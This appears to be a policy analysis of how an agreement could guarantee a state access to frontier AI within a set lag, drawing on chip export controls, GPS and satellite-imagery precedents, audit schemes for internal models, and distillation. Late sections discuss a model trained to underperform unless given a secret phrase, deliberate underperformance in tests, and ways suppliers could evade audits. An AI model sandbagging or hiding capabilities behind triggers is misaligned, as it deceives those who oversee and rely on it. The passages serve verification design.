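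The rule that followed in January was more exact. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of export licenses for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is just above the 20,800 that Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives for the MI325X, the best AMD chip the rule names. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the limit to fit them.

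| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| B200, the H200's successor | About 36,000 | 8 |

The H200 had about 44% of the B200's processing power. Nvidia had also announced a further generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, with memory more than four times as fast as the H200's.

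The rule limits quantity as well as quality. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and they may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. An access guarantee would also need a quantity rule, but one that sets a minimum, because a right to use a recent model is worth little to a state that may use it for only an hour a day.

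The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons that are in tension. It wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. But its head, Jeffrey Kessler, also said in a press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which requires China to buy a lot of chips.

China bought very few H200s at first. In late February, two months after the announcement, an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Kessler called exports so far "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, China was causing much of the delay. In August, James reported that Beijing had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case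 import licenses*, 2026). Washington was thought to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

More than eight months passed between Trump's announcement and those deliveries. If an AI agreement set a maximum lag of nine months and the supplier's officials took this long to turn permission into delivery, that delay would use up nearly all of it. A recipient would want the lag measured to the date its people can use the model, rather than the date of the licence.

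Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's family rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, but in November the company announced that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It had still not resumed shipments at the start of December.

Beijing had been discouraging the purchases. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes government pressure to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and cites a projection that domestic firms would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share wouldn't show that the domestic chips are as good, since buyers that can't or won't import have to buy at home. But Beijing's pressure suggests that a state may turn down a better foreign product to protect its own industry.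 The states most worth including in an access agreement are also the most likely to think this way.

Chinese developers also had ways to get computing power that the performance limits didn't cover. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). At the same hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers renting advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

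A rule against such renting had come into force only two weeks earlier, more than four years after the first limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get round the controls. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

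### A limit tied to the buyer's own chips

In August 2025 the same congressional chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a sliding rule of a different kind. Under House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce itself. If C(t) is the performance of China's best mass-produced chip and m is a small margin, the limit is:

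P(t) = (1 + m) × C(t)

The old practice set the limit two generations behind the frontier. This rule instead sets it above what the buyer already has, so the chips on offer would improve only if Chinese chips did, regardless of American progress. A separate cap would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's.

The margin has to be small because selling even moderately better chips would help Chinese firms compete with American AI developers, as the House Select Committee on China argued in a letter (2025). It also has to be large enough that someone wants the product. China was reluctant to buy even the H200, which was well above any small margin, so it is hard to see who would have bought chips under this formula.

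The idea would fit AI access better than it fits chips if C(t) were the best open-weight model. Otherwise, C(t) would stop rising for a recipient that has closed its own programme, and its access would freeze. With this change, guaranteed access would always be at least a little better than what the state could download. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* finds that American debate as a whole is moving back towards a sliding scale, because fixed thresholds go out of date and need repeated adjustment.

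### Taiwan's plants abroad

Taiwan limits its own chipmakers, mainly to keep the most advanced production at home. It first set fixed minimum feature sizes for the plants its companies could open in China, at 0.25 microns in 2002 and 0.18 microns in 2006. These limits were out of date almost at once. SMIC, which GAO noted was managed by Taiwanese nationals but funded from several countries, was already setting up to make 0.18-micron chips in 2002.

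In 2010 Taiwan switched to a sliding rule that required chip plants in China to be at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. This rule was workable. When TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, began producing 16-nanometre chips in Nanjing in 2018, it was starting on 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan, which were two generations ahead, after the 10-nanometre generation.

Taiwanese officials long described the limit for plants in friendlier countries as "N−1", meaning one generation behind the best process in Taiwan. In April 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to block investments abroad, and in late 2025 officials began to describe the rule as N−2. The gap doubled because the government had become more worried about losing its position as American pressure to move production grew, not because the technology had changed.

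The N−2 rule can be hard to apply because it isn't always clear what counts as a generation. TSMC was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona when it started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025. The 4-nanometre process is a refinement of the 5-nanometre one, and the 3-nanometre generation comes between that and 2 nanometres, so Arizona was two generations behind. TSMC also planned to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2027, which N−2 permits only once Taiwan has moved a generation beyond 2 nanometres. TSMC's next process, A16, was due in the second half of 2026, but it keeps the 2-nanometre type of transistor and mainly changes how power reaches it. The process after that was due in 2028. The Arizona plan complies if A16 counts as a generation, but is about a year early if it doesn't.

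GAO could measure a feature on the chip, but node names stopped corresponding to any physical width years ago, so they don't settle the matter.

An American customer who wants the newest kind of chip made in the United States doesn't have to wait for TSMC, because Intel began making chips with its rival 18A process in Arizona in 2025.

### Degraded satellite positions

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and from 1990 deliberately degraded its civilian signal under a policy called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers were accurate to within 100 metres horizontally 95% of the time, compared with about 22 metres for military users.

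A GPS receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites, which it calculates from the time each signal takes to arrive. The military made the satellites' clocks slightly wrong by an amount that kept changing, so that every distance was wrong too. Engineers undid this with a second receiver at a known location. Leaving aside the receivers' own clocks, suppose a satellite's deliberate error adds e to every measured distance. A user at true distance d measures:

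p = d + e + n

Here n is the user's small ordinary error. A fixed station nearby measures its own distance to the same satellite. Because it already knows the right answer, it can subtract it and broadcast what is left, which is e plus a small error of its own, s. The user subtracts that from p:

p − (e + s) = d + n − s

The method removes the deliberate error and most of the natural error that both receivers share, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so corrected civilian positions were often more accurate than the military's uncorrected ones. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections that brought errors to under 10 metres along American coasts, while another part of the government was still adding the deliberate error.

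The policy was also awkward for the United States. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military switched the degradation off because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones. In 1996 President Clinton announced that he meant to end the degradation within ten years, with yearly reviews from 2000, and he ended it on 1 May 2000. The government said it could now deny the signal in a particular region if necessary. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. By then Europe was building its own system, Galileo, partly because it didn't want to depend on a signal the American military controlled.

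Users could correct the GPS error because it was the same for everyone and anyone with one known position could measure it. An older AI model isn't wrong by a constant amount, so a recipient can't correct its output to match the frontier. The closer parallel is political, since European lawmakers drew much the same conclusion from the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 as Europe had from GPS.

### Sharper pictures from space

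The limit on commercial satellite images was the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers. Halving that width puts four times as many pixels on the same building. The United States began to license private high-resolution satellites in the 1990s. By then, France had been selling 10-metre images since 1986 and Russia had started to sell 2-metre ones.

The Commerce Department, which issues the licences, kept lowering the limit. The first American satellite of this kind took 1-metre images from 1999. In late 2000 the department licensed half-metre images on condition that the company held them back for 24 hours, which combined a capability ceiling with a short calendar lag. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take 0.41-metre images, but its owner had to blur them to 0.5 metres for everyone except the US government and approved customers. In 2014, when European half-metre images were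 already on sale, the department agreed to allow 0.25-metre images, starting six months after the company's next satellite began work.

In 2020 the US government largely stopped choosing a resolution limit for commercial satellite images. New rules instead classify each American satellite system by whether similar images are available elsewhere. If foreign companies already sell much the same images, the American company faces only minimal conditions. If only other American companies do, it faces somewhat more. A system with no equal can face extra temporary restrictions, which normally end within three years. Foreign competition had been pushing the limit down for two decades, and under the new rules it reduces restrictions directly.

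The limit on images of Israel was an exception, though it should have moved with the market from the start. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The department turned this sliding rule into a fixed limit of 2 metres and kept it for more than twenty years, even though half-metre images from a French satellite were on sale from 2012. Archaeologists who needed images of sites in the region eventually documented what foreign companies were selling, and in 2020 the department changed the limit to 0.4 metres.

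### Fixed numbers and sliding ones

| Case | Unit | Who updated it | What made it obsolete | The restricted party's other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Generations of feature size | Officials, case by case | Suppliers in Europe and Japan | Foreign machines and joint ventures |
| AI chips for China | Processing power, later also memory speed | Commerce Department | Redesigned chips and changes of policy | Domestic chips, smuggling, remote rental |
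| Taiwanese plants abroad | Microns, then generations | Taiwan's government | Chinese plants passed the micron limits | Other chipmakers |
| Civilian GPS | Metres of error | The president | Differential correction | Correction stations |
| Satellite images | Metres per pixel | Commerce Department | Foreign satellites | Foreign sellers |

A fixed limit is easy to check, but it falls further behind the best chips as they improve. When the January 2026 limit of 21,000 was published, the B200 had 1.7 times that processing power. If the best chip's processing power doubled every two years and the limit stayed the same, the ratio would be nearly seven after four years. A fixed limit in an access guarantee would likewise leave the recipient further behind over time, and the gap would grow faster because AI models improve much faster than chips.

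Sliding limits avoid the drift, but they have failed in two ways. Washington's two-generation practice moved with the frontier, but everyone else who sold the equipment ignored it. A supplier can hold a minimum lag only while nobody else will sell something newer. The Israeli image rule failed less visibly, because its limit moved only when an official did some research, and for years no official had a reason to.

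All of these were minimum lags that the stronger party imposed and could change on its own. China had no right to an H200, and a sailor had no right to an accurate position, so the cases are much better evidence about how suppliers' limits erode than about whether a supplier would keep a promise to hold a recipient's access close to the frontier. A recipient could borrow from the 2020 image rules, under which restrictions lapse unless somebody acts. An access agreement could set a date each quarter for recalculating the permitted gap and entitle the recipient to the newest model on public sale if the supplier misses that date.

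## How can a lag be tied to a frontier the recipient cannot see?

Nobody can check a permitted gap without knowing where the frontier is, and for unreleased models only the supplier knows that. If an agreement promises access no more than nine months behind the supplier's best model, the supplier can keep a longer lead by understating how good that model is, or by saying that it is still in training and doesn't count yet. The recipient can't easily show that either statement is false.

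Once a model is on sale, customers' complaints and researchers' tests provide evidence about it that its developer doesn't control. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company produces no such evidence, so even the company's home government depends on what the company discloses. Regulators can get stuck because they need information to establish that a law applies, but can't demand that information until they have established that it does.

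### When does the clock start?

Take Claude Mythos Preview, whose release dates are unusually well documented. Under a nine-month maximum lag, a recipient could have been entitled to it on any of four dates:

| The clock starts at | Date | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Mid-February 2026 (assumed) | Mid-November 2026 |
| First use by staff | 24 February 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
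| First outside partners | 7 April 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| General sale of a similar model | 9 June 2026 | 9 March 2027 |

A supplier can put off the end of training indefinitely, so it is a less objective starting point for the lag than it sounds. Kwon and Casper describe how companies can keep fine-tuning an internal system, connect it to new tools and split it into variants, with no release date to force a final version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so staff were using the model before it was finished. Other models finish training long before release. GPT-4 went on sale 218 days after its training ended, so a six-month lag would have run out about five weeks before ordinary customers had the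 model.

First internal use is harder to postpone because the supplier wants to use the model. But the agreement has to define "use", since even a tester who asks a half-trained model ten questions is using it. Charnock and colleagues draw a workable line by counting a model as internally deployed once it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining the company's core systems. The clock would then start the day the model began writing training code, even if the supplier called it a prototype for a year. Their definition includes models that outsiders can also use, whereas Kwon and Casper's covers only models unavailable outside the company. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internal when the first partners got it.

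A score threshold avoids arguments about whether a version is finished or in use. The clock could start whenever a version scores at least five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the last version that started a clock. At the recent average pace, this would happen about every four months. If the supplier could compare each version with the one just before it, ten one-point updates could add ten points without starting a clock. Kwon and Casper find this weakness in existing rules that let companies decide which changes are material.

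A threshold also gives the supplier a reason not to run the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At the average pace, the frontier would gain about three and a half points in 90 days, so roughly that much progress could go unmeasured.

### Counting from what outsiders can use

A recipient could count the lag from a model's public release instead of from the internal frontier. The supplier could then delay the start of the lag only by withholding the model from all its ordinary customers, which would cost it money. But the recipient's real lag would be the agreed lag plus however long the supplier holds a finished model before selling it, and the supplier controls that time.

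During a release pause like Anthropic's in November 2026, H grows by one day each day. The recipient catches up with the public frontier, so the calendar lag, the benchmark gap and the compute ratio all show full compliance. If internal work continued at the average pace of 14 index points a year, a one-year pause would hide a 14-point gap. An index of every developer's public models is more robust, but it fails if all the developers pause or if the one that pauses was already far ahead.

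If the supplier releases nothing for, say, six months, the agreement could switch to counting the lag from internal use. But a supplier that paused because its safeguards weren't ready could fairly object to giving a foreign government the same model. During a pause, the recipient might do better to ask for test results and a date for review.

Counting from the best model available to *any* outside customer shortens H. For Mythos, the count would have started 63 days before general sale. A dishonest supplier would then try to get around the rule, for example by calling a partner a tester, keeping the contract secret, or running the model itself and selling only the answers. The clause would have to cover anyone outside the company who gets the model's help with their own work, whether or not they pay. Military and intelligence customers would probably remain a loophole, because the supplier's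 government can classify their contracts.

### Getting the truth from the supplier

If the agreement does count from the internal frontier, the simplest check is a sworn declaration with a penalty for lying. A company that cared only about money would lie whenever its gain, G, exceeded the fine, F, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, p:

G > p × F

If hiding a model for six months is worth $500 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, a fine has to exceed $5 billion to deter a developer from doing it. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report leaves a record that regulators can use if it turns out to be false. But someone still has to discover that the report is false, and the researchers acknowledge that this is hard without access to the models. A better penalty than a fine might be to give the recipient any undeclared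 model as soon as it is discovered, so that the supplier loses the lag it lied to protect.

The declaration should also list every model that has done privileged tasks in the past 90 days, with the date each one started. This leaves less room for argument than asking a company to name its best model, because the meaning of "best" is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal models were active and for how long, but gave this a lower priority than how companies use and monitor them. That makes sense for safety, but the dates are the most useful part for measuring a lag.

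METR has come close to the kind of audit that could check such a list. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each agreed to provide their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about capabilities and the pace of progress. The companies had no right to veto the public report, although they had held that right over some earlier ones.

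However, these terms would have helped a supplier that wanted to cheat. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its unpublished information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, but an auditor would have to make them if the reference frontier were the best model at any company. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so an auditor who asked for the best model only on the first day would have missed it. An access agreement would need continuous auditing and should treat withdrawal as a breach.

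Training compute is harder to hide, because a large training run occupies a great many chips. If a supplier reports a run much larger than the one behind its best public model, and that run ended five months ago, the recipient can ask what it produced. A supplier could cheat by reporting one large run as several small experiments, or by making its gains in later training that the reports don't cover. Z.ai credited all of GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training on an existing base model, so a report limited to large pretraining runs would have missed it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical checks weren't yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

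The computing power that staff use for *running* models may be more revealing. Charnock and colleagues would ask what share of it goes to internally deployed models. To check a lag, the auditor could ask about models that the company doesn't sell. If staff do a third of their work on such models, a sworn statement that the company has nothing better than its public model needs explaining. Developers worry that such figures would reveal their research plans to rivals, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive ones only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

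Employees could also expose a hidden model, and the risk rises with the number who use it. If 500 people use the model, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 20 users, it is about 10%. A supplier can therefore hide a model by restricting it to a small team, but a small team will get less work out of it. More than two dozen insiders talked to Mills about unreleased models in 2026.

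The law would protect few employees who disclosed when a model came into use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Kwon and Casper note that New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, has no such protections. An engineer who reveals that a model was in use by March has shown that the supplier broke a promise to a foreign state, which isn't a safety incident, and may have given away a trade secret. The supplier's government would have to agree to protect that engineer by law.

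### A deposit that starts the clock

All these checks would be easier if the developer had to create a dated record whenever it started using a new model. Here is one way to do that, assuming a nine-month maximum lag and an auditor both governments accept.

1. Before a model does its first privileged task, the developer runs the file of weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and a change to a single weight gives a completely different one. In practice nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights.
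2. The developer tests the model on agreed benchmarks and seals the results by combining the scores with a long random number, r, and fingerprinting the two together. Without r, anyone could fingerprint every plausible set of scores until one matched.
3. The auditor records the date of both fingerprints and tells the recipient only that a deposit has arrived. The release clock starts.
4. Nine months later, the supplier gives the recipient the deposited model or a better one.
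5. The supplier reveals the scores and r. The auditor recalculates both fingerprints and compares them with the deposit.

If this had applied to Mythos Preview, the lag would have run from 24 February to 24 November 2026, whether or not anything had gone on sale in between.

If the fingerprints match, the recipient knows that these exact weights existed on the deposit date and that nobody has altered the scores since. The supplier doesn't have to reveal its weights or scores in the meantime, which removes one reason to refuse. The recipient also learns how often the supplier starts using a new model.

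The fingerprint covers only the weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, could have the same fingerprint even though one blocks advanced hacking. The auditor would therefore have to check the filters and reasoning limits separately. If the supplier hosts the model, the recipient never holds the file, so the auditor would have to take the fingerprint on the supplier's machines and confirm that those machines serve the recipient.

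A fingerprint also can't show that one model is closely related to another, because even an hour of extra training produces an unrelated string. A supplier could deposit a weak version in January and start using a much better version trained from it in February. The agreement would need to require a new deposit for every version that does privileged tasks, or at least every version that passes the score threshold.

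The most serious problem is a model that the developer never deposits. An auditor could look for one by picking machines at random in the supplier's data centres and fingerprinting whatever model each is running. If the hidden model runs on a fraction f of the machines and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding it is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 100 checks, the auditor has an 87% chance of finding a model that runs on 2% of the machines, but only a 10% chance if it runs on 0.1%. These figures assume that the auditor knows about every data centre, but a supplier could rent machines from another company. Inspection could also create new risks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that it is still unclear how to combine verification methods so that they cover each other's weak points without adding new vulnerabilities. For example,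 if a tool can read the weights on any machine, a thief could use it to steal them.

If a model deliberately underperforms in its tests, that matters less when the supplier has to deliver that same model, because the recipient gets it whatever the sealed scores were. But step 4 also lets the supplier deliver "a better one", and low sealed scores would let it pass off a weaker model as better. The auditor should therefore retest both models at delivery, with the same settings.

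A supplier that cheats more carefully could train the model to use its full ability only when a request contains a secret phrase, known to the supplier's staff but not to the recipient. Delaney and Acharya cite research from 2024 that produced "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions, and the same approach might hide skill. An auditor could rerun real tasks from the supplier's internal records on the delivered model and check whether its work is noticeably worse. That would help only if the records were complete and the supplier hadn't removed the phrase from them.

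### What existing rules reveal, and to whom

Governments already receive some information about internal models, though mostly about safety. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential quarterly summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, the state gets no underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries. The law also requires a developer to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that doesn't include foreign governments.

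New York requires similar summaries and makes large developers register, so the state knows which companies are developing frontier models but not which models they have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) recounts that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from both states' bills before they became law, while Illinois kept it in its own. California's rules may still tighten. The state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

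The European Union has stronger formal powers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, through an API or the source code, if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that nobody sells. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal use in the EU can bring a model under the Act, but a developer whose staff use it only in California could argue otherwise. One of the Act's recitals also excludes some models used for purely internal processes. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers write a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, and although they can request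 more, they have to know what to ask about.

In the United States, CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release. These tests might miss a model that its developer never intends to release. Delaney and Acharya want CAISI to start testing earlier in development, and want the government to require developers to disclose more about their most capable internal systems.

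The newest commitments come from the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for controls to monitor models' capabilities during training as well as deployment, which would produce information a lag auditor would want. The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the objection is sound, because without those definitions a supplier could hire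 the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow list of models to examine.

| Source of information | Who receives it | Could a foreign state use it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 quarterly summaries | California, which may share them with other American authorities | It has no right to see them |
| EU AI Act requests and evaluations | European Commission | The EU might learn something about its own suppliers, but other states have no claim |
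| CAISI testing | US government | Only if Washington or the developer shares the results |
| Auditors under the accord | An independent committee of the company's own board | The accord gives it no access |
| METR's pilot | METR, which publishes a report | Yes, but only what appears in the public version |

Governments could learn about internal models sooner if developers wrote a system card before each internal deployment and shared it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes. The paper suggests that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return. A recipient of guaranteed access would be offering its own restraint, and might reasonably ask for copies of the system cards.

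The supplier's government may well refuse, given that Washington interrupted even Britain's safety testing for a time. A recipient could then ask for only the date of each internal deployment, passed on by an auditor, without the model's name or anything about what it can do. The date would be enough to start counting the lag.

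## Can a recipient close the gap by training on the supplier's outputs?

A recipient with access to a model can save the model's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the behaviour of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Every answer a supplier provides is therefore possible training material, whatever lag the agreement sets.

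Distillation doesn't by itself bring the recipient closer to the frontier than its access already does. A student model that only imitates usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher, which the recipient can already use. But the recipient gains a model that nobody else can switch off, with only the filters the recipient chooses, and can keep training it. The supplier loses leverage, and the recipient has a head start if it ever resumes its own programme.

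### How a student learns

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after the words "take the tablets with", the teacher gives 60% to "food", 30% to "water" and 10% to everything else. In the fullest form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student sees all these probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

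Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and training averages it over every position in the text. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly.

API customers usually see only the words the teacher chose. The student then learns from the teacher's answers as it would from any other text, by reducing the average of

−ln q(y)

over the tokens y that the teacher wrote. From one answer it learns that "food" fits there, but it needs many answers to learn that "water" is half as likely. A recipient that holds the weights can calculate the full probabilities. It also has less need of a student, because it can train the teacher itself.

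A teacher model can also set tasks for a student model and grade its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude to grade answers against a rubric and to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. A student trained this way isn't limited to copying its teacher, and could in principle overtake it on some tasks.

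### What transfers

Early results were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned its confident style while closing little of the gap in ability, except on tasks the training examples covered heavily. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

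By 2025, base models had improved and teachers had begun to write out their reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Conditions for distillation were close to ideal, because DeepSeek had full access to the reasoning of R1, its own model, and the problems had checkable answers.

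Anthropic has since measured how much more a student model learns from full written reasoning than from summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, these figures don't show how much distillation helped overall.

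Mathematics, programming and software tool use seem to transfer best, because a capable base model already has much of the background and a computer can discard wrong answers. Broad factual knowledge transfers less well because the student gets only the facts that appear in the teacher's outputs. Anthropic also expects students to lose most of the teacher's safeguards. A student with these strengths and weaknesses would do better on public tests than on unfamiliar work. Open-weight models show that pattern, although training for the tests would also produce it.

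A recipient that trains on the supplier's outputs still needs a good base model, chips, and engineers who can choose the questions, discard bad answers and run the training. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of computing power, but gives no figure. A state that has closed its national programme may run short of engineers before chips.

### The accusations of 2026

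Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later Anthropic published counts of exchanges with Claude for three companies, and it added Alibaba in June. All four rows use this measure.

| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Main targets |
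|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering |

Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the first three companies and almost 25,000 to Alibaba. By September it had raised its count of Alibaba's exchanges to more than 151 million between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That period overlaps the earlier one, so the two totals can't be added.

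These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment details and other records, in some cases to named researchers, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to repeat the work. Mahmood (2026) testified to Congress that other American developers, including Google and xAI, have made similar complaints.

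DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025. In comments to reviewers released with the R1 paper in *Nature*, its researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that might include AI-written text. Beijing has responded more politically, warning in September 2026 of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

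The US government has accepted most of the companies' case. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3.

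In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the four developers Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of the six developers' work.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and both American models came out that summer, so they could have helped train only later versions of R1 and V3. The timing of the Kimi K3 claim is possible but tight, because the June suspension left Moonshot with only about eighteen days of access to Fable 5 before Kimi K3 launched. Either distillation can add a lot at the end of training, or Fable 5 contributed less to Kimi K3 than officials imply.

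The US has been slow to act on the distillation allegations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation in the spring, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that as of mid-October Washington had not put the developers on its export blacklist in response to the allegations. Lawmakers have focused on proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and defence contracts.

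### How many months does it save?

None of these accusations includes a sound estimate of the time saved. The three agencies refer to "significantly shorter" development but give no number. Anthropic suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off both distillation and illicit access to chips. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at seven months, so this would add 5 to 17 months. But Anthropic's estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and the company is arguing for both.

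Benchmarks can't settle it either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, points out that scores don't distinguish copied ability from a developer's own progress. A better test would be to train two student models from the same base model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and compare their scores on private benchmarks. The difference could then be converted into months of progress at the frontier's rate.

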